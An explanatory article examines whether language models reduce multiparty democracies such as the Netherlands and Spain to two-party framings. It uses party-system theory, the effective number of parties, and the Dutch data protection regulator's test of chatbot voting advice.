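# Do language models carry two-party political assumptions into multiparty democracies?

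## Party systems and what the claim says

A party system is the set of parties that compete for power in a country and their established ways of contesting elections and forming governments. These systems differ widely between democracies. In November 2026, Americans who wanted to influence which party would control the House of Representatives had two realistic choices, the Democrats and the Republicans, and those two parties share all 435 seats. A year earlier, Dutch voters chose from 27 lists of candidates. Fifteen lists won seats in the 150-seat lower house, and the two largest won only 26 each. The three parties that then formed a cabinet hold 66 seats together, ten short of a majority.

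In the two-party system of the United States, two parties win nearly all the seats and one of them normally governs alone. In a multiparty system like that of the Netherlands, three or more parties matter to who governs, usually through coalitions. People in both countries now put political questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous collections of text that include a great deal about American politics. This raises the suspicion that a model asked about Dutch or Spanish politics may describe it in American terms, with two parties or two sides standing in for ten or fifteen parties. *Compression* means that an answer shows fewer parties, or fewer dimensions of disagreement, than the country has. Measuring it requires some idea of how many parties a country has, which is harder to settle than it sounds.

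### Why some countries have two parties

The standard account comes from the French political scientist Maurice Duverger's *Political Parties* (1951). Under plurality voting, each district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose three parties have 40, 35 and 25 per cent support in every district. The largest wins every seat, and the smallest wins none despite having a quarter of the vote. Duverger called this the mechanical effect. It leads to the psychological effect, in which many supporters of the smallest party see the result and vote next time for whichever front-runner they dislike less. Donors and ambitious candidates make the same calculation. After a few elections the third party has lost most of its votes, even if a quarter of the public still agrees with it.

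Proportional representation removes most of this pressure. The Netherlands allocates all 150 parliamentary seats in a single nationwide district, and a party needs only enough votes for one full seat, about 0.67 per cent. Volt, a small pro-European party, won one seat in 2025 with 1.1 per cent, so its voters had little reason to worry about wasting their votes.

People call this Duverger's law, though it is only a tendency. Plurality voting disadvantages parties that are weak in a given district, so a small party whose voters all live in one region can still do well under it. Spain's system falls between the American and Dutch ones. It divides seats proportionally within provinces, which range from two seats in Soria to 38 in Madrid. Small provinces have too few seats for proportionality to help a small party. At the general election of 29 November 2026, the Catalan pro-independence party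 ERC won 11 seats with 3.0 per cent of the national vote, while Frente Amplio, a left-wing alliance whose voters are spread across most of the country, won 10 seats with 5.3 per cent.

### Which parties count

The Netherlands can be counted as having 27 parties, fifteen, or fewer, depending on which ones matter. In 1968, Jean Blondel sorted Western democracies mainly by the two largest parties' combined share of the vote. He called a system two-party if that share was above roughly 90 per cent, and two-and-a-half-party if it was about 75 to 80 per cent and a much smaller third party took most of the rest. The usual example of a two-and-a-half-party system is West Germany, where the small Free Democrats repeatedly decided which of the two big parties would govern. Systems with a lower share were multiparty, and Blondel split these by whether one party, with around 40 per cent of the vote,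 was much larger than the others.

The three countries differ widely on this measure. The two main American parties took about 98 per cent of the House vote in 2026. In Spain, the conservative PP had 32.5 per cent and the socialist PSOE 28.9 per cent, or about 61 per cent combined, with nine-tenths of the vote counted, according to EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026). The top two Dutch parties together won less than 34 per cent.

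In *Parties and Party Systems* (1976), Giovanni Sartori proposed counting parties by their leverage rather than their size. A party counts if it has either coalition potential or blackmail potential, and a party with neither is left out even if it wins a respectable share of the vote. A party has coalition potential if a feasible governing majority has at some point needed or used it. It has blackmail potential if its presence changes how the governing parties compete, even if it never enters government. The Italian Communists are the classic case of blackmail potential. Other parties kept them out of national cabinets for more than four decades, but Italian politics in that period can't be explained without them.

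Spain shows why Sartori distrusted size. After the 2023 election Junts, a Catalan party with seven seats, supplied votes that the socialist Pedro Sánchez needed to stay prime minister, and it extracted an amnesty law in return. In 2026 Junts won five seats. But the PP, the far-right Vox and the PP's small Navarrese ally UPN now have 186 seats together, ten more than a majority, and no one needs Junts to form a government. Its size hardly changed and its leverage collapsed. (Sartori judged relevance over a run of elections, so he would probably not have struck Junts off the list after one bad night.)

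His typology combines this count with ideological distance. In a predominant-party system, one party wins an absolute majority of seats in election after election, even though its rivals are free to compete and win. Japan's Liberal Democrats did this for years after 1955. The next type is the two-party system. Moderate pluralism, the moderate multiparty type, has three to five relevant parties that are not too far apart ideologically. They form two alternative coalitions and compete for voters in the middle. Polarised pluralism, the polarised multiparty type, usually has more parties, some of which reject the political order itself. Centre parties govern, the hostile oppositions on either side cannot combine to replace them, and voters move towards the extremes. Weimar Germany and the French Fourth Republic are the standard examples.

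Moderate pluralism matters most for judging language models. In such a system, several parties form two sides, so a description of only the two sides would be incomplete but still accurate about how governments change.

### The effective number of parties

Sartori's rule takes judgement, and two experts can apply it to the same country and disagree. In 1979 Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera published a formula that needs only the parties' shares:

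$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of party $i$, in votes or in seats, and $N$ is the *effective number of parties*. Squaring makes large parties weigh more than small ones. If you pick two seats at random, allowing the same seat to come up twice, the sum of squares is the chance that both belong to the same party. $N$ is the number of equal-sized parties that would give the same chance. It is 5 for five equal parties and lower if their shares differ.

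In the United States, the Democrats passed 258 House seats on 22 November, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). By 5 December they had 260, with two seats still open. If both go to the Republicans, the seat shares are 0.598 and 0.402. Their squares add up to 0.519, and one divided by that gives an effective number of parties of 1.93. The figure for the previous House, with 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, was 2.00. The landslide lowers it slightly because one party now holds a larger share of the seats.

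For the Netherlands, it is easier to square the seat counts and divide at the end. The five largest parties won 26, 26, 22, 20 and 18 of the 150 seats, and the squares of those numbers add up to 2,560. The other ten parties hold a quarter of the chamber, but their squares add only 196. Dividing 150 squared by the total of 2,756 gives an effective number of parties of 8.16. Vote shares give a slightly higher figure, about 8.6. Since the election, seven members have left Geert Wilders's PVV to form their own group, and one member of the farmers' party BBB now sits alone, which raises the seat-based figure to about 9.1.

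Election-night reports gave Spain's PSOE 116 seats. According to El Español's *El voto CERA le da un escaño más al PSOE* (2026), ballots from Spaniards abroad then moved one seat in A Coruña from the Galician nationalist BNG to the PSOE, leaving the BNG with two seats and the PSOE with 117. With 133 seats for the PP, 52 for Vox and the rest for smaller parties, the effective number of parties in parliament is 3.56.

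| Chamber | Parties with seats | Seats held by the top two | Effective number (seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 2026 | 2 | 100% | 1.93 |
| Spanish Congress, 2026 | 13 | 71% | 3.56 |
| Dutch lower house, 2025 | 15 | 35% | 8.16 |

Spain and the Netherlands have similar values in the second column but very different ones in the last. Even the count of 13 parties is debatable, because it treats Frente Amplio as one party. The alliance's ten seats belong to six organisations, and counting those separately gives 18 parties. The effective number barely changes (3.57), which is a good reason to prefer that measure to a raw count.

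But it has a serious weakness, which is that it can give the same value to very different chambers. Three parties with 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the seats give 2.99, and none of them can govern alone. A chamber where one party has 55 per cent, three have 10 per cent each and fifteen have 1 per cent each also gives 2.99, although the largest party can govern without the others. Grigorii Golosov proposed an alternative formula in 2010 that gives extra weight to the largest party and separates the two cases (2.90 and 2.24), but most researchers still use Laakso and Taagepera's. Neither formula accounts for what the parties believe or whom they would work with.

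### Lines and blocs

The number of parties in a country doesn't determine how many dimensions they disagree on. Ten parties could differ only over how high taxes should be, in which case they would fit on a single line. A two-party system can have more than one dimension of conflict. In the mid-twentieth century, many Southern Democrats in the US Congress voted with their party on economic questions but against its Northern wing on civil rights, so no single line describes those votes well.

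The usual source for the positions of European parties is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which began in 1999. Every few years, its organisers ask political scientists in each country to place the parties on scales from 0 to 10, then average the answers. The economic scale runs from parties that want the state to tax, spend and regulate, at the low end, to parties that want it to do much less of all three. The experts also give each party an overall left-right position. Researchers use both the overall and the economic scale as a left-right axis, and the economic one is easier to separate from cultural disputes. The cultural scale, GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist, so a party that favours abortion rights and same-sex marriage scores low and a party that puts order and tradition first scores high.

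Dutch politics is hard to follow with only one of these dimensions. D66, a liberal party, has campaigned for years to let older people who consider their lives complete get help to die. The ChristenUnie, a small Protestant party, opposes this on principle. Neither is extreme on economics, so they are fairly close together on an economic left-right axis but far apart on the cultural one. The PVV has combined a demand to stop asylum with a promise to abolish the amount that patients must pay before their health insurance covers them. Judged by its asylum policy it is a far-right party, but judged by its health policy it is closer to the left. Describing Spanish politics requires another dimension, for how much power the central government should have. The Basque nationalist PNV is Christian democratic and would fit on the centre-right, but in 2023 it voted to keep the socialist Sánchez in office.

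But Spain in 2026 is also a good example of a multiparty system that competes as two *blocs*, groups of parties that run separately but that everyone expects to govern or oppose together. EcoAvant grouped the election-night seats into 186 for the PP, Vox and UPN and 129 for the PSOE, Frente Amplio and the Valencian party Compromís. In *Claves del 29N*, an analysis for the public broadcaster RTVE, Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán (2026) likewise contrast a broad majority of the PP and Vox with a left that gained only in the country's peripheries. Euronews' *Spain's Popular Party wins election, secures majority with far-right Vox* (2026) also pairs the PP with Vox. If the formula counts each bloc as one party, with the overseas correction, and leaves the nationalist and regional parties separate, the effective number of parties falls from 3.56 to 2.37, which is close to a two-party system.

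A chatbot that answers "who won in Spain?" with "the right" gives a fair answer, but it leaves out the 34 seats held by parties in neither bloc, and in 2023 such parties decided who governed. The same answer to "which party fits my views?" would be close to useless, because a conservative who cannot stand Vox needs to know that the bloc includes other parties.

The Dutch parliament does not divide so neatly into two sides, even on the question of who won. The cabinet consists of D66, the right-liberal VVD and the Christian democratic CDA, and it needs ten more votes to pass a law. It can get them from the alliance of Greens and Labour, which has 20 seats, or from the conservative JA21 and the strict Calvinist SGP, which have 9 and 3. The government can therefore rely on the left for one law and the right for another. A two-sided account would misdescribe how this parliament works, though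 it would be mostly right for Spain's. A test that penalises every two-sided answer will count some accurate answers as compression.

### Voting aids and how models learn

Long before chatbots, voters in multiparty countries could use online voting aids such as StemWijzer in the Netherlands and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany. The makers of these tools write a few dozen policy statements and ask the parties to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The user responds to the same statements, and the tool compares the answers. Wahl-O-Mat gives a party two points for an answer identical to the user's, one point if only one of them is neutral, and none for opposite answers. Statements that the user marks as important count double. It then ranks the parties by their share of the possible points. A party with 1 per cent of the vote is scored in the same way as the largest party. A single score can't show separate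 dimensions of disagreement, so some tools, including the Dutch Kieskompas, also plot the user and the parties on two axes. Unlike these tools, a chatbot has no table of party positions unless someone gives it one.

A language model's way of handling politics comes from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and adjust it to reduce its errors. The model picks up facts about parties and common ways of talking about politics, and it generally learns best what appears most often. In post-training, developers teach the model how to answer users. They supply sample conversations, have people or other models rate its replies, and adjust it towards replies that rate well. Whether a model refuses to give voting advice, lists every party or picks one depends heavily on this stage. American assumptions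 could enter in pretraining, through the volume of writing about Congress, or in post-training, through guidelines that treat political fairness as fairness between Democrats and Republicans. Adding more Dutch newspapers to the pretraining text might help with the volume problem but would not change the guidelines.

### Three claims in one

The suspicion that language models apply two-party assumptions to multiparty democracies involves three separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other two.

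The simplest version of the claim is that models name too few parties. To test it, a researcher can describe many different voters to a chatbot, record which party it recommends to each, and see how widely the recommendations spread. The Dutch data protection regulator ran a test of this kind before the 2025 election and found that chatbots kept steering voters to the same two parties. The effective number of parties can measure the spread. A chatbot that recommended only the five largest Dutch parties, in proportion to their seats, would score 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the chamber. But the chamber is the right comparison only if the invented voters resemble the electorate. If the researcher invented equal numbers of voters for all fifteen parties, a perfect adviser would score 15, and a score of 8 would be a sign that the recommendations were too concentrated.

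The claim about dimensions is that models order politics along one line with two poles. A chatbot could name all fifteen Dutch parties and rank them from left to right, passing any test that counts parties while still confirming this claim. Conversely, an answer could mention only four parties but treat taxes, asylum and assisted dying as separate questions. Voters who don't fit on the line reveal the difference. If somebody wants a larger welfare state and a more traditional society, a model with only one line has to get one of those preferences wrong.

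The third is the *American-origin claim*, that the weight of US political discourse in training causes the compression. Compressed answers alone cannot establish this. Testing it requires comparisons in which the training text differs, or at least a proxy for it does, such as the language of the question or the country where the developer works. The Spanish coverage shows why these comparisons are needed. Journalists in Madrid described a thirteen-party result as right against left because that is largely what it was for the purpose of forming a government. Training text drawn only from the Spanish press would therefore still include frequent descriptions of politics as two-sided.

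## Why a model might reduce many parties to two, and other explanations

The argument for the American-origin claim begins with the amount of English in pretraining data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put the English share at about 93 per cent for GPT-3 and 90 per cent for Llama 2. Meta's breakdown for Llama 2 gave Dutch 0.12 per cent and Spanish 0.13 per cent. Both models are old, but developers of leading models rarely publish such figures now. Nayeem and Rafiei also found that American forms of English were more common than British ones in every collection of training text they checked. That finding concerns words like "color" and doesn't show how much of the text is about American politics. Still, Americans write most of the text in American English, so it probably reflects their politics too.

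The volume of American text would lead a model to describe Dutch politics in American terms only if the model also filled gaps in what it had learned about the Netherlands with patterns from the United States. There are many articles about Geert Wilders, for example, and far fewer about the climate policy of the ChristenUnie. A model asked about that policy might rely on a more general pattern, such as conservative Protestants opposing climate laws. This would be a reasonable guess about the United States but a bad one about the ChristenUnie, which was one of the parties behind the Dutch climate act. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) argues more generally that models trained on one dominant tradition of political discourse may misread others, but does not settle whether this happens with parties. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and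 Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the policy stances in training data and those that models express, but this correlation does not show how many parties the models recognise.

Some American political terms fit a two-party system but not a multiparty one. "Bipartisan" makes little sense in the fifteen-party Dutch parliament, where journalists use *kamerbreed* ("across the chamber") for a proposal that nearly everyone supports. "Third party" would cover thirteen of the fifteen. An American liberal is on the left, but the Dutch VVD, which wants lower taxes, also calls itself liberal. Because a model writes one fragment at a time, each depending on the text before it, a stock phrase can shape the rest of an answer. After writing "both sides of the debate", for example, a model is likely to describe only two.

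But two-sided politics began outside the United States. The political terms "left" and "right" come from the seating of the French National Assembly in 1789. British newspapers, which are also in the training text, were describing politics as government against opposition before the Republican Party existed.

Any two parties' positions can be placed on a single line, so text about only two parties does little to teach a model to separate economics from culture. The model could learn that restricting immigration goes with cutting public spending, as it often does for Republicans. If it applied that rule to the Netherlands, it would expect the PVV to defend the health insurance deductible, which the party promised to abolish. Poland is a better place to look for such errors than Western Europe, where parties of the economic left also tend to be culturally liberal. Poland's Law and Justice party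 combined Catholic traditionalism with a large new child benefit in 2016, and a model that treats economics and culture as one dimension should place the party too far to the right on economics.

American influence is easiest to document in post-training. Anthropic rewards its Claude models for answers that nobody could identify as "conservative" or "liberal", according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that began with US English and took topics from US party platforms. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* pairs opposing positions on subjects from US politics.

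The companies published these tests during a partisan dispute over AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which told agencies to buy only models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and called diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* says the tests are probably linked to the order. But Anthropic's approach predates the order. A correction to Roytburg's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (2025) notes that the training started in early 2024. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that, apart from Grok, chatbots had not changed much politically in response to Washington.

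Whether a model reduces many parties to two depends less on the direction of this pressure than on the number of sides it involves. A model can follow a rule against sounding conservative or liberal by giving one left-wing view and one right-wing view, and the rule gives it no reason to mention the Christian democrats. The effect should be clearest when someone asks for a summary of a debate. When someone asks for voting advice, the same training might just as easily lead to a refusal or a long list of parties.

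### Explanations that do not need America

A model trained only on Dutch newspapers would still see some parties' names much more often than others. If a voter's views fit several parties, the model may choose the name it has seen most often. Under this *prominence* explanation, the model therefore names the most-discussed party on each side.

Germany offers some evidence for this. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) told Google's Gemini 3 Flash how 6,022 voters in the 2025 German election viewed taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. They also calculated which party was closest to each voter, using party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey and giving more weight to issues that mattered more to the voter. Gemini chose the same party as this calculation for just under 70 per cent of voters.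 But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the calculation, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent.

Most of the errors were between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations came mainly from voters whom the calculation had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of Die Linke's recommendations went to the social democratic SPD. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in training data. If so, the reason would have to be media attention, perhaps on immigration in particular, rather than popularity with voters, since the CDU/CSU won the election and still lost recommendations to the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's familiarity with the AfD: Gemini may treat the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration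 than the experts do. The CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens all received roughly the share they should have, so this is not a two-party result.

*Real bloc competition* is the one explanation in which the model has made no mistake, because the parties do compete as two blocs. The PP and Vox together won a majority in Spain's election of 29 November 2026, so a model that reports a victory for the right is correct. The explanation fits the Netherlands and Germany less well. Before the 2025 Dutch election, all the major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). In Germany, the CDU/CSU likewise refuses to govern with the AfD. Both are on the right but do not form a bloc, so a model that treats them as interchangeable has misunderstood German politics.

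*Source access* matters because many chatbots search the web before answering. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two of its models did so for 92 and 95 per cent of test questions about the US midterms. The answer then depends partly on which pages the search finds and can open. A party with a readable manifesto online has an advantage over one that published a scanned document, and a newspaper that blocks AI companies is left out altogether. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test, so a good score there doesn't rule out bias from the sources a search finds.

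*Polistemics* (2026) tested how models handle German and Dutch party positions when the source material is good, vague, contradictory or missing. When the material was good, answers about each German party scored between 94 and 99 per cent on a measure that includes faithfulness and impartiality. When it was missing, answers from the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke than for the other parties. The test measured the quality of answers, not voting advice, but it shows that a disadvantage for one party can depend on the source material.

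The answer format can reduce many parties to two even if the model isn't biased towards any of them. Suppose a voter is clearly on the Dutch left but the model can't tell which party fits best. It gives GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of Greens and Labour, a 30 per cent chance of being the best match, the Socialist Party 25, the Party for the Animals 20, D66 15 and Volt 10. Over many such voters, the correct recommendations would have an effective number of parties of 4.4. A model that must name one party maximises its chance of being correct by naming GroenLinks-PvdA every time, however small that party's lead, so the effective number falls to 1. If the same thing happens with five parties on the right, the model recommends only two of the ten parties.

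The effect of answer format depends on uncertainty, so a detailed description of the voter should weaken it. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that chatbots almost never recommended the CDA, BBB, the SGP or DENK, even to voters whose positions matched one of those parties perfectly. Answer format could explain that only if the models also lacked accurate information about those parties.

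The way a question presents the choices also affects how a model divides the vote. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, had models play South Korean voters in the 2017 presidential election. Qwen3 gave the top two candidates 98.6 per cent of the vote, when they had won 65.1. It gave the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9 per cent instead of his actual 21.4. Kang then listed Ahn first, described his pledges in as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and presented the election as a three-way race. Ahn's share rose to 18.8 per cent, with no change to the model or its training text.

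Kang made all three changes together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The effective number of candidates rose from 1.7 to 2.6, still well below the real 3.6, because two smaller candidates who had actually won 13 per cent between them got only 2.3 per cent in the simulation. The model now produced a three-way race instead of a two-way one, much as the new prompt described it. Kang also suspects that sorting the simulated voters into progressives, moderates and conservatives pushed them towards the two main camps.

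### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| American origin | More compression in English than in the national language; less in nationally trained models; economic and cultural positions fused | The same compression whatever the language or training text, with the two axes kept apart |
| Prominence | Recommendations follow polls and media coverage, and change when these do | A little-discussed party comes out on top |
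| Real bloc competition | Two-sided answers for Spain but not for the Netherlands | Equally two-sided answers for both countries |
| Source access | Answers change when the model gets different documents or loses web search | The same parties dominate whatever the sources |
| Answer format | Less compression when the model may name or rank several parties | Longer lists still leave out the same parties |

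The language test is harder to interpret than it looks. Foreign newspapers write about Wilders much more than about Henri Bontenbal, who led the CDA in 2025, so English text would favour the PVV even if all of it came from London. A chatbot asked in Dutch may also search Dutch websites, which changes its sources along with its language. Models also differ in how much they respond to language. In a Swiss test, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that language barely mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude but changed the political positions of Mistral and Llama. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found that language explained about five times as much systematic variation as the choice of model. However, they measured where a model's neutral answers fell between two opposing arguments and did not count parties.

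Nationally trained models have a similar problem, because developers outside the United States also use a lot of English web text. In Kang's simulation, the Korean model EXAONE gave Ahn 0.9 per cent, no better than Qwen3 and slightly worse than the American model Llama, at 1.7. This is some evidence against the American-origin claim but doesn't refute it, since EXAONE may have learned American habits from English text. It could also have learned about South Korea's own two large political camps from Korean newspapers.

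The best test is probably whether a model merges the axes, because a party's fame or online visibility does not by itself change its position on taxes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places models and Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties in the same expert-survey space, which makes it possible to check for this. The German results contain a hint of it. The BSW, a party founded in 2024, is left-wing on economics and strict on immigration, and Gemini assigned a sizeable share of its expected voters to the AfD. A model would do this if it inferred a party's other positions from its stance on immigration, but also if it had seen the AfD's name far more often than the BSW's.

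### Several causes at once

These explanations can all be true of the same answer. American text might give a model a tendency to sort parties into two sides, media coverage might determine which party represents each side, and a request for one best match would then exclude the other parties. These causes can also strengthen each other. If GroenLinks-PvdA has a slight advantage in the training text, a chatbot will rank it a little higher when it can list several parties, but may name it almost every time when it must choose one.

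Several causes can act together, which makes experiments harder to interpret. If a model stops reducing many parties to two when users ask for five, the single-answer format was necessary for the reduction, but the training text may still have determined which party came first. Researchers would have to vary the language, the sources and the format separately and in combination to find out how much each contributes.

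Chatbots may favour two parties for reasons other than an American template. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *AP warns* (2025) that chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases. An American template would explain why there were two favourites, but not why the right-wing one was the PVV rather than the VVD, which is closer to Ronald Reagan's Republican Party. Prominence easily explains the choice of the PVV, which led the polls. It doesn't explain as well why the CDA hardly ever came first, since both the CDA and GroenLinks-PvdA were closing in on the PVV, unless the model was picking only one party from each side. Evidence that American text was responsible would have to show that the concentration weakens when models are trained on less of it, or that models make mistakes Dutch text would be unlikely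 to produce, such as saying that the PVV defends the health insurance deductible. A model trained entirely on Dutch talk shows could have favoured the same two parties if Wilders and Frans Timmermans, the GroenLinks-PvdA leader, had received most of the airtime.

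## Chatbot voting advice in the Netherlands

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, journalists reported that people were asking chatbots whom to vote for and getting slanted, random or false answers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which coordinates AI supervision in the Netherlands and enforces data protection law, tested this. The PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came first in 56 per cent of cases. How far this result shows chatbots reducing a multiparty field to two parties depends on which voters the AP invented and what it asked the chatbots to do.

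### How the test worked

The AP describes the design in its periodic report on AI, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, whose sixth edition came out in February 2026. The AP used policy statements from two voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to write voter profiles that matched the positions of particular parties. It gave these profiles to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral), asked each for the three parties that suited the voter best, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind the profile.

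Researchers can check a chatbot's advice to invented voters because they know the right answer. For example, the chatbot should recommend the CDA to a profile that agrees with the party on every statement. Real people may vote for a party because they like its leader or because their parents voted for it, so a chatbot that fails to guess their vote may still have given them sensible advice.

Press accounts give different numbers of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), gives 200 for each of the fifteen parties then in parliament, which would make 3,000. Both figures would be correct if the AP wrote 100 profiles per party from each of the two voting aids, giving 1,500 per aid, but this is a guess. The discrepancy hardly affects the results,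 because even 1,500 profiles put to four chatbots produce 6,000 answers, enough to keep the random error on a figure like 56 per cent to about one percentage point.

It matters much more that, as the Euronews account implies, every party had the same number of profiles. Each of the fifteen parties should then come first in 6.7 per cent of cases, and any two combined in 13.3 per cent. A chatbot that recommended the PVV in proportion to its support among real voters would have failed this test, even though its advice might look reasonable.

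### The vacuum cleaner effect

The PVV came first in about 30 per cent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25 per cent, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Each party had the same number of profiles, so the PVV came first about four and a half times as often as it should have, and GroenLinks-PvdA nearly four times as often.

The AP calls this a *stofzuigereffect*, or vacuum cleaner effect, because one party on each side draws in the voters of its neighbours. The chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV. They put D66, the VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals first much less often, and they almost never recommended parties in the centre. They hardly ever chose the CDA, BBB, the SGP or DENK, a party with many supporters among Dutch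 Muslims, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

In those exact matches, a chatbot that misses the party is wrong, because the voter shares that party's position on every statement. Other misses may not be real mistakes, because if the AP varied the answers within each party's set of profiles, some profiles written for one party may have ended up just as close to another.

The published shares imply that roughly 42 per cent of the chatbots' first choices, at least, were wrong. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA came first in 55 per cent of cases but should have done so in only 13.3 per cent, and the estimate assumes that every profile written for those two parties got the right answer. The error rate is higher if the chatbots also made mistakes among the other thirteen parties. Atkinson and Saproza's German test looks better, since Gemini agreed with their calculation for almost 70 per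 cent of voters, but Germany has fewer parties to confuse and they used a newer model.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the AP's project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models are statistical machines, and that if a voter is clearly on one side, a model picks a party on that side that "seems like a safe choice". He added that models may fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues but not all.

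This is plausible given what the task requires. Without a voting aid's table of party positions, a chatbot has to supply the positions of fifteen parties on about thirty statements, about 450 in total, before it can count agreements. It would be much easier to base its recommendation on the voter's most striking answers. Suppose a voter wants stricter asylum rules and more development aid. This combination suits the CDA much better than the PVV, which wants to end development aid. A model that relies mainly on the asylum answer will still recommend the PVV.

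### Fifteen parties in, about five out

The effective number of parties measures how much the chatbots' advice was concentrated on a few parties. All fifteen parties had the same number of profiles, so an adviser that matched every profile to its party would score 15.

The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA account for 55 per cent of the first choices, but the effective number also depends on how the other 45 per cent were divided. It is highest if the remaining parties shared them equally. Four of the thirteen received almost nothing, which leaves nine parties with 5 per cent each:

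$$N = \frac{1}{0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 9 \times 0.05^2} = 5.7$$

It is lowest if the choices were as concentrated as possible. Assuming that no other party passed GroenLinks-PvdA's 25 per cent, the extreme case is one more party with 25 per cent and another with 20:

$$N = \frac{1}{0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.20^2} = 3.9$$

The true value is probably closer to 5.7, because D66, the VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals all sometimes came first, and none of them came close to the two leaders. Losing about ten of fifteen parties is a severe reduction, but it still leaves far more than two.

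One of the four chatbots came much closer to a two-party result. It put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 80 per cent of cases. Twelve parties together should have had that share, so at least two-thirds of the chatbot's first choices were wrong. Its effective number of parties was at most about 3.1, and lower if it chose one of the two more often than the other. The AP's press release doesn't name the chatbot.

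That chatbot also raises the overall figure. Assuming all four chatbots gave the same number of answers, the other three put one of the two parties first in about 48 per cent of cases on average. That is more than three times the correct share, but over half of their recommendations went to other parties. The claim that chatbots reduce Dutch politics to two parties is therefore fair for one of the chatbots but exaggerated for the other three.

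The AP also asked for three parties each time, so no complete answer could present the Netherlands as a two-party country. A voter who got the PVV first would have seen two alternatives below it. The compression appears only when thousands of answers are added up, so an individual user could not have noticed it.

The request for three parties also helps test the answer-format explanation, under which there should be less compression when a model may name several parties. The 56 per cent figure covers only first places, so format could account for some of it. But according to the February report, chatbots almost never advised centre parties, and this finding is not limited to first place. If it applies to all three places, the chatbots had room for the CDA and still left it out, so format cannot be the main reason for the omission.

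### Why these two parties?

The chatbots seem to have favoured the biggest party on each side rather than the most extreme. The Socialist Party is further left on economics than GroenLinks-PvdA and should have done better if the chatbots favoured extremes, but it came first much less often. Al Jazeera reported that the chatbots favoured parties on the fringes, and the AP described the result as a polarised picture of Dutch politics. Those descriptions are misleading about GroenLinks-PvdA, a mainstream alliance led by Frans Timmermans, a former European commissioner.

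This fits the prominence explanation, since forecasts had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA winning the most seats, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien note. The results for the other parties make it harder to say what kind of prominence would produce this pattern. The table compares what the AP and the press reported about the recommendations with the seats each party won in the elections before and after the test.

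| Party | Chatbot recommendations | Seats, 2023 | Seats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | First in about 30% | 37 | 26 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | First in about 25% | 25 | 20 |
| JA21 | Unexpectedly often | 1 | 9 |
| VVD | First much less often | 24 | 22 |
| D66 | First much less often | 9 | 26 |
| Socialist Party | First much less often | 5 | 3 |
| Party for the Animals | First much less often | 3 | 3 |
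| BBB | Almost never | 7 | 4 |
| CDA | Almost never | 5 | 18 |
| SGP | Almost never | 3 | 3 |
| DENK | Almost never | 3 | 3 |

If prominence means the amount of text written about a party over the years, the VVD should have done very well, since its leader Mark Rutte was prime minister from 2010 to 2024. BBB should also have appeared regularly, since it won the March 2023 provincial elections in a landslide and later joined the cabinet. If prominence means current standing in the polls, the weak showing of these two parties is easier to understand, but the CDA's is still hard to explain, because The Jakarta Post reported that it was closing in on the PVV.

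The CDA's absence makes sense if the chatbots picked only the leading party on each side. In that case, fame would explain which party they picked, but not why they sorted the parties into sides. Training on American text is one of several possible explanations for the sorting.

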